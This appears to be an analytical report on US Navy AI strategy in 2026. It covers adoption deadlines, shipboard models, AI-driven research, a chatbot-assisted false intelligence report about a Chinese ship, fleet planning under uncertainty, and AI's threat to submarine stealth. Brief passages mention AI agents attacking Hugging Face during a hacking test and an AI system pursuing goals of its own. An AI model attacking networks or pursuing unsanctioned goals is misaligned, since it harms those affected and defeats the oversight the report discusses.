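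The best-documented gain so far is in hunting sea mines. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that Project AMMO cut the time needed to retrain mine-recognition software from 12 months to six days, and the time to install it on underwater drones from six months to six days. If one step follows the other, a change that took a year and a half now takes 12 days. Domino sells the software and has a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million, so these figures need independent confirmation. The explanation is believable, though. Software updates used to wait for vehicle maintenance, and the project separated the two. This large improvement came from reorganising the work and didn't require an unusually capable model.

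### Deadlines and the AI War Council

Most of the strategy's deadlines fall in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 December 2026. The dates below combine those in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), MeriTalk and GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*:

| Deadline | What the Navy has promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the AI War Council |
| | Begin putting generative AI aboard ships |
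| | Bring in at least five AI capabilities or supporting technologies |
| | Keep one authoritative register of naval AI projects |
| | Plan the training and posts for more AI specialists |
| | Start reporting how well the most important cycles perform |
| 31 March 2027 | Deliver automatic security classification |
| | Demonstrate the flow of operational data from the field to central systems |
| 30 September 2027 | Merge duplicate data services |
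| 30 September 2029 | Double the number of qualified data and AI specialists |

An outsider could check these commitments, which makes the strategy more useful than most documents of its kind, but they are commitments to adopt existing AI. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, had set the same direction in his *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026. In it he complained that the Navy treated AI as "experimental rather than foundational", according to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), and he told a conference that week that he wasn't satisfied with the Navy's progress. The six goals of Cao's strategy cover operational AI, data, infrastructure, governance, staff and partnerships. None of them involves considering how a much more capable system would affect the fleet.

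The War Council comes closest to contingency planning. It will choose the most valuable uses of AI and allocate resources to them. Cao has also told it to approve in advance the changes to data sharing, classification and AI deployment authority that the Navy would make in wartime. A commander would then have the authority on the first day of a war, without waiting for lawyers and security officials to agree.

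A war would trigger those changes, and the published descriptions mention no equivalent for an AI emergency. The council could easily add one by deciding now who can order every ship to stop using a particular model, what evidence that person needs, and how crews would do the work without it. The Navy could need such an order long before anyone builds a superintelligence, for example if a supplier discovers that its model is leaking data.

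### Models on ships without a connection

Cao wants large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and AI agents to run directly on warships and with Marine Corps expeditionary units. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the systems have to keep working when an enemy jams or cuts communications, and sailors would build their own applications on them.

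The Navy had already started on part of this. In February John Phelan, then Navy secretary, presented a Data Edge Collection Kit that records what happens aboard a ship so that the Navy can retrain its models with the data. FedTech quotes him as saying that the kit turns ships into "learning systems, not static platforms". Collecting data on board also partly solves the transport problem, because a ship can store what it can't send ashore.

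A ship with its own model would be better prepared for several of the crises that planners have rehearsed, because it could keep using AI after officials had isolated a data centre ashore or an enemy had bombed one. But a faulty model would also keep running. The Navy could withdraw the model from its shore offices in an hour, while a submarine that received messages once a day might use it until the next message arrived. Every crew would need to practise switching off the AI and carrying on without it.

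Babick's *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* takes the perspective of a destroyer's second-in-command, who needs AI that keeps running without a satellite connection. The officer also wants sailors who trust the AI enough to rely on it but still use their own judgement. No deadline in the strategy addresses this last concern, and an average time to effect would probably look better if sailors accepted the AI's output without question.

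One pilot project suggests that maintenance is a sensible place to begin. Fox (2026), in *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces*, describes an assistant for maintaining the SPY radar. It runs on local computers and looks up relevant documents before it answers. A technician who gets bad advice will usually find out when the radar still doesn't work and can then try something else, but a captain given bad advice about an approaching aircraft may have no second attempt. Fox thinks the hardest problems are organisational, such as getting skilled people close to where crews need them, and this would be just as true with a far better model.

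### Research by AI

The Office of Naval Research's *Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) has a longer time horizon. The office funds science from the first observation of a principle to trials in realistic conditions. Its chief, Rachel Riley, wants it to make large, deliberate bets instead of giving every field a little money, which she calls "peanut butter spreading".

The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) will concentrate on what it calls "Only ONR" problems. Projects must promise a transformation rather than a small improvement, and must meet a need so specific to navies that private companies are unlikely to pay for the work. AI and autonomy is one of 11 focus areas, and includes machine learning, groups of cooperating agents, perception, the control of autonomous systems, testing, and "adversarial AI", which includes attempts to deceive or disrupt AI systems. Companies spend far more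 than the Navy on general models, so leaving most of that work to them seems reasonable.

AI would also change how the office does its other work. According to Riley's strategy, the human mind has been the main limit on the speed of science, and AI might even "conduct the actual research aimed at discovery, invention and innovation". The office calls this "research by AI", in contrast to research on AI. At first, AI would search very large numbers of possible combinations, for example of ingredients in a material. The office will also look for methods in which AI generates hypotheses, and for methods that nobody has discovered yet. Programme officers would get AI assistants to follow new papers, find researchers and do routine paperwork. DefenseScoop's *ONR launching ‘research by AI’ initiative* connects this to the wider push by Hegseth and Cao to use AI in offices as well as in combat.

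The aim is for physical science alone to limit how fast a project goes. That limit can be severe. Suppose a new sonar takes five years: three for theory and design, and two for building it and testing it at sea. If AI made theory and design ten times faster, the whole project would still take about two years and four months, slightly less than half the original time. However good the AI became at theory and design, the project would take at least two years. Navies would gain more in fields where most of the work happens on a computer, such as cryptography or software for finding patterns in sonar recordings.

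Somebody must also check what the AI produces. The strategy lists human review, experiments and "independent AI critique", and says that people and experiments "reintroduce the human bottleneck". An AI critic would be much faster, but it would be reliable only if it were independent of the AI it checks. Suppose an AI produces 20 flawed designs. A critic that finds 90% of all flaws would let two through. If the critic can't detect half of the flaws because it was trained on the same data as the designer, it would find nine of the other ten and let 11 through. The office promises human oversight and guardrails in every case. It could test how much the two systems' errors overlap by planting known mistakes in designs and counting how many the critic misses.

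This document comes closer to discussing transformative AI than any other naval document published in 2026. A system that could do research by itself across many fields would meet most definitions of the term. But the office treats such a system as a tool that the Navy will own, and its strategy does not discuss what would happen if China had a better one or if the system pursued a goal of its own.

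The office has two good opportunities to do so. Each focus area will have a 15-year roadmap, spanning three of the Pentagon's five-year budget programmes. The office will also hold "Focus Area Crosswalks", where scientists, fleet operators and planners discuss how new technology might change naval warfare. The discussions must stay within limits set by "the current state of S&T" (science and technology), which would rule out most scenarios about transformative AI. One session a year without that limit would cost almost nothing. The undersea group could ask, for instance, which of its 15-year projects would still be worth funding if AI made ocean sensing advance ten times faster.

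### Earlier advice and other navies

The Navy has had advice on AI safety since at least October 2019, when the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) published *AI Safety: An Action Plan for the Navy*, by Larry Lewis. CNA also favoured adoption. A CNA paper describes AI as "a transformative technology offering significant military advantages" to nations that can adapt it and put it into operation. "Transformative" there refers to ordinary AI, used well. Making AI safe also supports adoption, because crews are more likely to use a system that the Navy has made safe.

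Four months after the action plan appeared, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including one that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Safety is not among the six goals in the Navy's new strategy. The closest goal is governance, under which the Navy wants to "accelerate change and push risk determinations to the lowest level". Decisions at that level need a fast system for sharing reports of failures. A junior commander may well understand the risks to one ship better than an office in Washington does, but can't see that the same model has just failed on three other ships.

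Australia's navy looks much further ahead, to 2040, in its 2020 strategy for robotics, autonomous systems and AI. The strategy is mainly about combining crewed ships with machines that operate above, on and below the water. Here, AI is the software that lets the machines do their jobs. The long horizon suits ships, which last for decades, but the navy wrote the strategy two years before ChatGPT was released and could not have foreseen how quickly general-purpose models would improve. Such a long plan needs occasional revision more than one that ends in 2027.

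The Royal Navy takes its AI policy largely from the Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 describes a future "hybrid" fleet in which uncrewed vessels work alongside warships and submarines. One part of the plan, Atlantic Bastion, would combine ships, aircraft and sensors to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. These plans use AI that largely exists already. Britain has particular reason to plan for more advanced AI, because all of its nuclear weapons are on submarines. A sudden advance in undersea sensing would help Atlantic Bastion but also threaten the British deterrent.

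Japan's defence ministry issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, covering the Maritime Self-Defense Force along with the other services. The ministry chose seven fields for AI: finding and identifying targets, intelligence, command and control, logistics, uncrewed equipment, cyber security and office work. It hopes that AI will help it cope with a shrinking population, which makes sailors hard to recruit. This motive for adopting AI differs from Cao's, which is to learn faster than an enemy. The shortage of recruits could make the Japanese fleet more dependent on AI than other fleets, since a ship designed for a small crew has few spare people to take over when the software fails.

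### Speed against alignment

The US Navy took its attitude to risk from the AI Acceleration Strategy that Hegseth announced in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) set up a series of "pace-setting projects" to speed up adoption, each under a single leader. The leaders report progress every month to the deputy secretary and to the under secretary for research and engineering, and had six months to give a first demonstration to users. Both officials also sit on the committee that Section 1535 created to discuss systems more advanced than today's, but that committee only has to meet every three months.

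GenAI.mil is one of the main ways the Pentagon spreads AI. Launched in December 2025, it had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to The Decoder. That is about half of the roughly three million people the Pentagon wants to reach, by the count in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. On 31 August the department added a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified work, according to Oliverio (2026), *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. This was seven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The launch shows how little such an incident slowed adoption, although a chatbot that drafts documents is much less dangerous than agents in a hacking test.

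Cao's strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The Decoder takes "alignment" to refer to AI systems, its usual meaning in AI research. However, the passage concerns a "wartime" approach to risk assessments and organisational obstacles, so the word could also mean agreement among the offices that must approve a project. The practical effect is similar either way, because officials may put a system into service before they have finished checking it or before everyone responsible for it agrees.

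There is a serious argument for this. Cao's strategy predicts that in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". Wagner pointed to Ukraine, where one side can counter the other's new measure in less than 24 hours. Cao writes in the strategy's foreword that American naval forces shot down hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026. A ship under such attack can't wait a month for better software. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, makes a different argument, that leadership in AI lets the United States influence the standards that others follow. Also, no AI is perfectly aligned, so a navy that required perfect alignment could never use AI.

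Learning quickly is very valuable when errors are rare or small, but a few large errors can cancel the gain. Suppose one navy updates its software every day for 90 days, and each update improves its performance by 1%. It ends about 2.4 times as effective as it began. A more careful navy that updates every five days, with the same 1% gain each time, ends only 1.2 times as effective. Now suppose that because the first navy checks less, some of its updates make performance 10% worse. With six bad updates out of 90, it would still end slightly ahead of the careful navy. With seven it would end behind, and with nine it would be less effective than when it started.

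The numbers are invented, and the best reply to the objection is that a real navy would remove a bad update when it noticed the damage. A fast navy therefore most needs to be able to notice errors and reverse them, and an average time to effect measures neither ability. The Navy could also measure the share of changes it later had to withdraw and how long each withdrawal took.

If one staff officer misjudges a type of ship, colleagues with different experience may disagree, but a model used by 1.5 million people may give many of them the same wrong answer on the same day. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that AI changes the information and timing that make force possible, as well as adding firepower. If so, shortening the time for review can affect both whether a country uses force and how well it fights.

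The judgement could be right for current AI but not for more capable systems. A poorly aligned maintenance assistant would give some bad advice about a radar, but a poorly aligned system that can break into networks could launch another attack like the Hugging Face one from inside a warship. The potential harm grows with each new model, while the harm from a few weeks' delay stays roughly the same in peacetime. Cao and Hegseth do not set a level of capability at which the Navy should reconsider. They could choose one that staff can recognise, such as the point when a naval AI system is first allowed to change other systems without a person's approval.

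### The Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 tests the judgement on a real decision, though the only account comes from anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) cites a CNN report of 18 September that, during the United States' war with Iran, American forces in the Middle East nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of false intelligence.

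According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report. Officers treated it like any other report, and forces began to prepare. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to write it, and stopped the operation.

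Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* attributes the details about the armed boarding party and the aircraft to only two people each. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command that supplied the original information did not respond to CNN. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their reports are not independent confirmation. Some went further than CNN. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* warned of World War III, whereas CNN's source said that the report "almost started a war".

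CNN also couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The chatbot may or may not have been connected with GenAI.mil, so nobody can blame the acceleration strategy for the error, although it had been in force for some months and encouraged analysts to use AI. The episode came before Cao's strategy and involved a special operations command, not the Navy's own staff.

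If the account is accurate, the chatbot made a factual mistake and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. Ynet relays CNN's view that people who act on false AI output are a more immediate danger than AI out of control. The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because an answer that might have made a senior officer suspicious in an email looked like an experienced analyst's work in a standard report. Adding a clear label and a list of the original sources would have taken a few minutes.

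Analysts made similar mistakes long before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The accusation embarrassed Washington and angered Beijing, but the dispute moved slowly enough for the two governments to agree on a search. In 2026 the forces were apparently about to board before anyone checked.

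Checking a report is worthwhile when the chance of preventing a serious error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, is greater than the harm done by the delay. Suppose one in 50 AI-assisted reports of this kind contains a serious error, and a day's review would catch half of these errors. Review would then prevent a serious error in one case out of 100, so it is worthwhile if wrongly boarding the ship would be more than 100 times as bad as waiting a day. A freighter at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles in that time, and aircraft and satellites can usually follow it. A fight with China would surely be more than 100 times as bad as that delay.

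But the same calculation favours acting quickly when a missile will strike in 90 seconds. Even a short delay could lose the ship, so the Navy has to test the system beforehand against thousands of simulated attacks. The general judgement that slowness is the greater risk doesn't distinguish between these cases. A better rule would let commanders act fast when they have only seconds or can easily correct a mistake, and would require an independent check before they use force against a country that isn't in the war.

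A check like that needs clear instructions, but one of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a person's involvement would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Officials said there is no single standard for verifying AI output, according to Hindustan Times. Another source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services, but gave no figure. Without a count of errors, nobody in the department can say whether one report in 50 is too high or too low.

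### The assessments that Congress requires

Congress had already ordered a partial remedy in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The section gave the secretary of defense until June 2026 to form a team from across the department, led by the chief AI officer, to assess AI models. By June 2027 the team must produce a common framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, with standards for performance, testing and security, and guidelines for those it may adopt later. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

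At present, two navy commands can test the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions. A shared framework would give them common tests, so a ship's captain could see how often a model misidentifies cargo or aircraft, and buyers could compare a new version with the one it replaces. The Navy can also use the guidelines for future models to state what it would need to know about a much more capable system before putting one on a ship.

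But Cao wants generative AI aboard ships from the end of 2026, about six months before the framework is due and a year before the department must finish its assessments. If the length of task that AI can complete continues to double about every four months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the models available in January 2028 will complete tasks about eight times as long as the first models on ships can. An assessment of the older models would then be a poor guide to the ones in use. The team could reduce this problem by requiring a short standard test each time a supplier changes a model, and a full assessment only for larger changes.

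Tests of a model alone would also have missed much of what went wrong with the Chinese ship. An analyst trusted a chatbot, the format hid the chatbot's part in the work, and officers didn't ask about the source until late. If the chatbot was a commercial one outside the Pentagon's systems, the team might never have assessed it. The Navy could instead test the whole process by giving several groups of analysts the same invented cargo list with a false clue in it, letting half of the groups use AI, and recording how many reports reached a commander with the error still there.

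## Choosing ships, submarines and budgets when forecasts disagree

A navy can test a new AI model in weeks and withdraw it within an hour, but it keeps a ship for decades. The US Navy has called the Columbia class, its next ballistic missile submarine, its top priority since 2013. It bought the first of 12 boats in fiscal 2021 to start replacing 14 older ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). The builder expects to deliver the first boat in 2028, but the Navy's fiscal 2027 budget request gives March 2029, according to the defence website 19FortyFive. Each boat should serve for 42 years, so the first would retire in about 2071.

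Destroyers last nearly as long. The Navy has bought the Arleigh Burke class since fiscal 1985 and had ordered 94 by the end of fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs*. It designed the earliest of these ships to serve for 35 years. Shephard Media's *US Navy extends life of 12 Arleigh Burke destroyers* reports that 12 of them will serve an average of four years longer, with the extra service falling between 2028 and 2035. In 2025 the Navy planned to start buying a successor, DDG(X), in fiscal 2032, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy’s DDG(X) Next-Gen Destroyer funding rises to $153.5 million* (2025). Plans for a new battleship have since made that date uncertain.

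Funding also takes years to arrange. The Pentagon asks Congress for funding one year at a time, within a five-year programme, and the services start work on each request about two years before they receive the money. An official who proposed a new type of vessel at the end of 2026 would normally aim for funding in fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. The department can sometimes move money between programmes sooner, but not enough to pay for a class of ships.

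### What the growth in AI implies over those periods

If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in two years and become 64 times as long. The same arithmetic gives absurd results over the time it takes to build a ship:

| Decision | Time until it takes effect | Doublings | Growth in task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a new programme in the budget | 2 years | 6 | 64 times |
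| Buy the first Arleigh Burke destroyer | 6 years | 18 | 262,000 times |
| Buy the first Columbia submarine | 8 years | 24 | 17 million times |

If the 16-hour task length that METR measured in spring 2026 doubled 24 times, it would reach about 134,000 working years for one person. Nobody knows what such a task would be. The trend will either break or lose its meaning well before a submarine ordered today is ready, so the Navy can't use it to predict what AI that submarine will meet.

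Even the two-year figure is very uncertain. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but 196 days since 2019. Over two years, the faster rate would multiply task length by nearly 300 and the slower rate by 13. Starting from 16-hour tasks, AI would reach tasks of more than two working years at the faster rate and about five working weeks at the slower rate.

The starting point is uncertain too, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take a skilled person that long, so a model's results on a handful can change the estimate a great deal. METR's March 2026 correction matters less, because it lowered recent values by up to 20%, a difference AI would make up in less than six weeks at four months per doubling. Most of the tasks also involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so success at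 them is weak evidence that AI could design a hull or find a submarine.

### Planning around assumptions

Planners are unlikely to get better forecasts in time, but they can look for decisions that depend less on forecasts. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains in full the method behind signposts. The US Army wanted to know how it might have to fight 30 years later, and had been extending current trends into a single likely future. RAND's researchers thought this worked well enough in the stable years of the Cold War but could go badly wrong after the Soviet Union collapsed.

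The method begins with an existing plan and has five steps. Here they are applied to a destroyer that must carry its own AI because an enemy may jam its connection to shore:

1. **Find the important assumptions.** An assumption is important if the plan would have to change without it. One might be that the ship will always have enough electricity and cooling for its computers.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false before the plan ends. Much larger AI models could do that here.
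3. **Choose signposts.** The fleet might ask for a model that needs more power than a normal refit can supply.
4. **Choose shaping actions,** which try to keep the assumption true. The Navy could pay for smaller models that use less power.
5. **Choose hedging actions,** which prepare for its failure. The Navy could build spare space, power and cooling into the hull.

The Navy has included this hedge in its ideas for DDG(X), which would have more spare space, weight, power and cooling than the latest Arleigh Burke ships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG(X) Next-Generation Destroyer Program* (2026). The Navy wants that margin for later equipment and weapons such as lasers, so the margin would be useful even if AI models stopped growing.

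Planners can't take every action at once. Dewar and colleagues say an action can wait if the organisation would have time to complete it after a warning that an assumption is failing. If there won't be any warning, the action can still wait as long as the organisation could act quickly enough after the assumption fails. A navy could wait to buy more computers for its destroyers, since it can install them in a refit, but it must choose the size of the hull before the yard cuts any steel.

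The Army's planners needed help imagining changes that current events didn't suggest. RAND asked 16 people, about half of them serving officers, to imagine they had slept for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army did by then. One question was whether the United Nations had an army that could enforce its decisions. The questions showed which changes the participants thought would matter most, without anyone having to predict them. RAND then matched the questions with the Army's assumptions and built four imaginary worlds, in each of which one assumption had failed.

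Clear signposts for the political worlds were hard to find. If the United Nations sent troops to one conflict, that could be an exception, and even several deployments might not prove that the UN was replacing the United States. Signposts for technology were easier to find because a rival usually demonstrates a weapon some time before deploying it. Transformative AI may be more like the political case, since laboratory progress can be gradual and secret.

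Dewar and colleagues also retell a success story from business. In the 1980s the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners imagined a Soviet Union that opened up to the West and sold Europe much more gas, and they named Mikhail Gorbachev as someone who might lead such a change. Shell worked to reduce the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When prices collapsed, it could buy oil reserves for half their price six months earlier. However, the story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who advocates scenario planning, and companies whose scenarios misled them have less reason to publicise the fact.

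### Robust and adaptive plans

Robust decision making puts more of the work on a computer. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and water agencies in the American West have since used it to plan for drought. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, took it into security policy in work for the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The usual steps are:

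1. List the choices, the uncertainties and the results that matter, and build a model that connects them.
2. Run the model for hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertainties, without first deciding which are likely.
3. Calculate each choice's regret in each future. Regret is the difference between the result of that choice and the best result anyone could have had in the same future.
4. Search for the conditions in which a promising choice does badly, such as fast AI progress combined with late ships.
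5. Change the choice to reduce that weakness, and run the model again.

Officials consider probabilities at the end, when they can ask the narrower question of how likely the bad conditions would have to be before they chose something else. People who disagree about the date of AGI may well agree on whether its chance is above or below a particular figure. The drawback is that this method needs a model, and a model of AI's effect on naval war would contain a great deal of guesswork.

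Adaptive planning puts more weight on what happens after the decision. In Warren Walker and colleagues' 2001 version, officials choose a basic plan, list the ways it could fail, and take protective measures at the start. They also choose signposts, which are measures to monitor, and give each one a trigger and a prepared response. For a navy, a signpost could be the share of patrols that uncrewed vessels complete without help. If that share stayed above 90% for two years, the navy might cancel the last three crewed ships and order uncrewed ones instead. Planners can use robust decision making to help find such conditions.

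### A fleet choice worked through

Suppose a navy can keep its planned order of crewed ships, move a fifth of the money to uncrewed and easily upgraded vessels, or delay the whole order for five years. AI progress may be slow, medium or fast. These invented scores, out of 100, measure how useful the fleet would be in 2045:

| Choice | Slow AI | Medium AI | Fast AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the order | 90 | 60 | 20 |
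| Move a fifth | 80 | 75 | 50 |
| Delay | 50 | 60 | 70 |

Crewed ships are the best purchase if AI advances slowly, and a navy that delays ordering them will have too few ships. But if AI advances quickly, crewed ships will be out of date soon after delivery, and a navy that waited can order something better.

To calculate regret, subtract each score from the best score in its column. Keeping the order with fast AI scores 20 when 70 was possible, for example, so the regret is 50:

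| Choice | Slow AI | Medium AI | Fast AI | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the order | 0 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Move a fifth | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Delay | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |

A navy with no idea of the probabilities could choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is to move a fifth of the money. This limits how far the navy can fall short of the best choice, but it loses 10 points if AI progress turns out to be slow.

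If officials are willing to give probabilities, they can multiply each score by its probability and add the results:

| Chance of slow, medium and fast AI | Keep the order | Move a fifth | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | **77** | 76 | 54 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 67 | **72.5** | 57 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 46 | **63.5** | 63 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 35 | 58 | **66** |

If the chance of medium progress stays at 20%, keeping the order is best when the chance of fast AI is below 12.5%, moving a fifth of the money is best between 12.5% and 54%, and delay is best above 54%. Two admirals who put the chance of fast AI at 20% and 50% should therefore make the same choice, despite their different forecasts.

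Adding a poor option to the list can change which of the other options the greatest-regret rule favours. Suppose somebody adds a fourth choice, an almost entirely uncrewed fleet, that scores 30, 50 and 95. The best score with fast AI is now 95, so the greatest regret from moving a fifth rises to 45, while the figure for delay stays at 40. The rule now favours delay, although the navy has learned nothing new about either choice and the uncrewed fleet is a poor one by the same rule, with a greatest regret of 60. An official who wanted delay could get it by adding the right option to the list. Planners should therefore look at the whole table and at the probabilities at which the answer changes, and not rely on greatest regret alone.

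### Whether AI could expose missile submarines

Buying missile submarines is a bigger gamble on the future than buying destroyers. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because an attacker can't find them all, so some would survive to retaliate. A Columbia-class submarine has to be able to stay hidden until about 2071 to be worth its full price.

Water carries sound much better than light or radio, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery and propellers. Active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for an echo, but other submarines can hear the pulse from much farther away than its sender can detect them. Stefanick points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French missile boat collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Warmer seas may make submarines even harder to hear. *Climate change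 and military power* (2024) found that acoustic detection range is shrinking in most of the areas it examined.

A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but this signal weakens with the cube of distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive would reach only about twice as far. The manufacturer of one current sensor claims a range of 1,200 metres. To reach 10 kilometres, Coy's upper limit for the near future, the sensor would have to be nearly 600 times as sensitive. According to CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection*, lasers can scan wider areas from the air, but only to a depth of about 200 metres, which some people expect to increase to 500.

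Detection range matters because the ocean is so large. Suppose a hunter moves at 20 kilometres an hour and can detect a submarine up to 10 kilometres away on either side. It sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour and needs 25,000 hours, nearly three years, to cover 10 million square kilometres once. The submarine may also move into water that the hunter has already searched. If *T* is the time for one full sweep, the chance of finding the submarine by time *t* is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). Reaching 95% takes three full sweeps, and 99% takes more than four, as Stefanick explains. A single hunter would need more than eight years to reach 95%, while 100 hunters would need a month. AI that doubled the detection range would cut that month to about 16 days, but the attacker would still have to build 100 expensive hunters.

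Detection also produces false alarms. A search requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If the software makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000, somebody has to investigate ten false alarms every hour. Less sensitive software produces fewer false alarms but misses more real submarines. Better AI could improve this trade-off, though it can't recover a signal that never reached the sensor. Stefanick cites theoretical work in which tracking software fails above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. The threshold depends on the sensors, so an attacker might have to improve those as well as the software.

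Forecasts still differ sharply on whether submarines will be able to stay hidden. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans* (2020) used software for reasoning about uncertain evidence to consider which detection technologies might arrive in the next 30 years. A summary, ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), concludes that the advantages of missile submarines are "likely to evaporate". *AI drone ships new sensors could leave submarines few places hide ocean*, from City St George's, argues that each improvement in AI and computing makes temperature, salt and the seabed less of an obstacle to detection. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that, of the technologies in this debate, only AI for passive sonar could improve detection, and only gradually.

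| Source | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stupples, an engineer cited by Asia Times | Mid-2030s | Oceans could become transparent, as radar made the skies |
| ANU | 30 years from 2020 | Submarines probably lose their advantages |
| Stefanick | 20 years from 2025 "and beyond" | Enough submarines survive to retaliate |
| Sanchez | "The coming decades" | A threat is highly unlikely |

Stefanick and Sanchez have the better case for AI that helps people use sensors they already understand. Stefanick also expects defenders to benefit first, because sensors are easier to place in home waters than across a distant ocean. If a country's seabed sensors find an intruding submarine at three times the rate that the intruder finds the country's missile submarines, the defender detects the other side first 75% of the time. This advantage applies more to Russia and China, which keep their missile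 submarines in protected seas, than to the United States, which relies on the size of the open ocean.

Submarines have been vulnerable to an opponent with a large enough technical advantage even when the ocean was far from transparent. For much of the Cold War, American submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines from port, and the admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet later recalled knowing "exactly where they were". The American submarines could do this because they were much quieter, an advantage Stefanick doubts the United States will regain.

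Transformative AI might produce such an advantage by accelerating undersea sensing tenfold, as Pruet and colleagues imagined. Neither Stefanick's calculation nor Coy's covers that case, although Coy suggests that machine learning could help separate a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise. That noise limits current sensors more than their sensitivity does.

AI could also lower the cost of finding submarines with known physics. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the conditions for a successful disarming strike have always been possible to meet, but too expensive. Coy repeats an estimate that a transparent ocean would need about a million floating magnetic sensors, even if each had a range of 10 kilometres, which is roughly enough to cover every ocean. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take only about 32,000, before allowing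 for overlap. If automated factories cut the price of a sensor from $200,000 to $20,000 (both invented figures), the cost of that smaller network would fall from $6.4 billion to $640 million. The attacker would still have to replace lost sensors and prevent sabotage by the other side, and the submarines might move elsewhere.

Chinese claims go further. DW describes Chinese research on a self-learning network that would adapt to submarines' attempts to evade it. Some Chinese articles claim that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted by Asia Times, note that it would need many connected layers of sensors and a lot of data about its targets. If ten submarines were attacked and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving, at least one would survive about 40% of the time, and a single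 boat could destroy many cities. But their chances might not be independent, since a network that found one boat by a new method would probably find the others too.

None of the published estimates extends to 2071. Stefanick's 20-year estimate ends when the first Columbia boat will have served for 16 years, although he expects his conclusion to hold for longer. A planner therefore has to treat the submarines' invisibility as an assumption that is probably sound for the 2030s but may or may not hold in the 2060s.

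Assumption-based planning suggests how to act on that. The Navy may get no warning, because a rival that could find its submarines would keep that secret, and it couldn't replace them quickly, because a new missile submarine takes more than a decade. Some hedges should therefore start now, such as decoys, further quieting, and keeping bombers and land-based missiles in service. Britain has fewer hedges because it has no other nuclear forces. As a signpost, the Navy could give a separate team the best available AI and every sensor it can borrow, and ask it each year to find one of the Navy's own boats, a test whose result a rival can't fake. If the team ever followed a boat for a week, the Navy would have to assume that others could do the same or soon would be able to.

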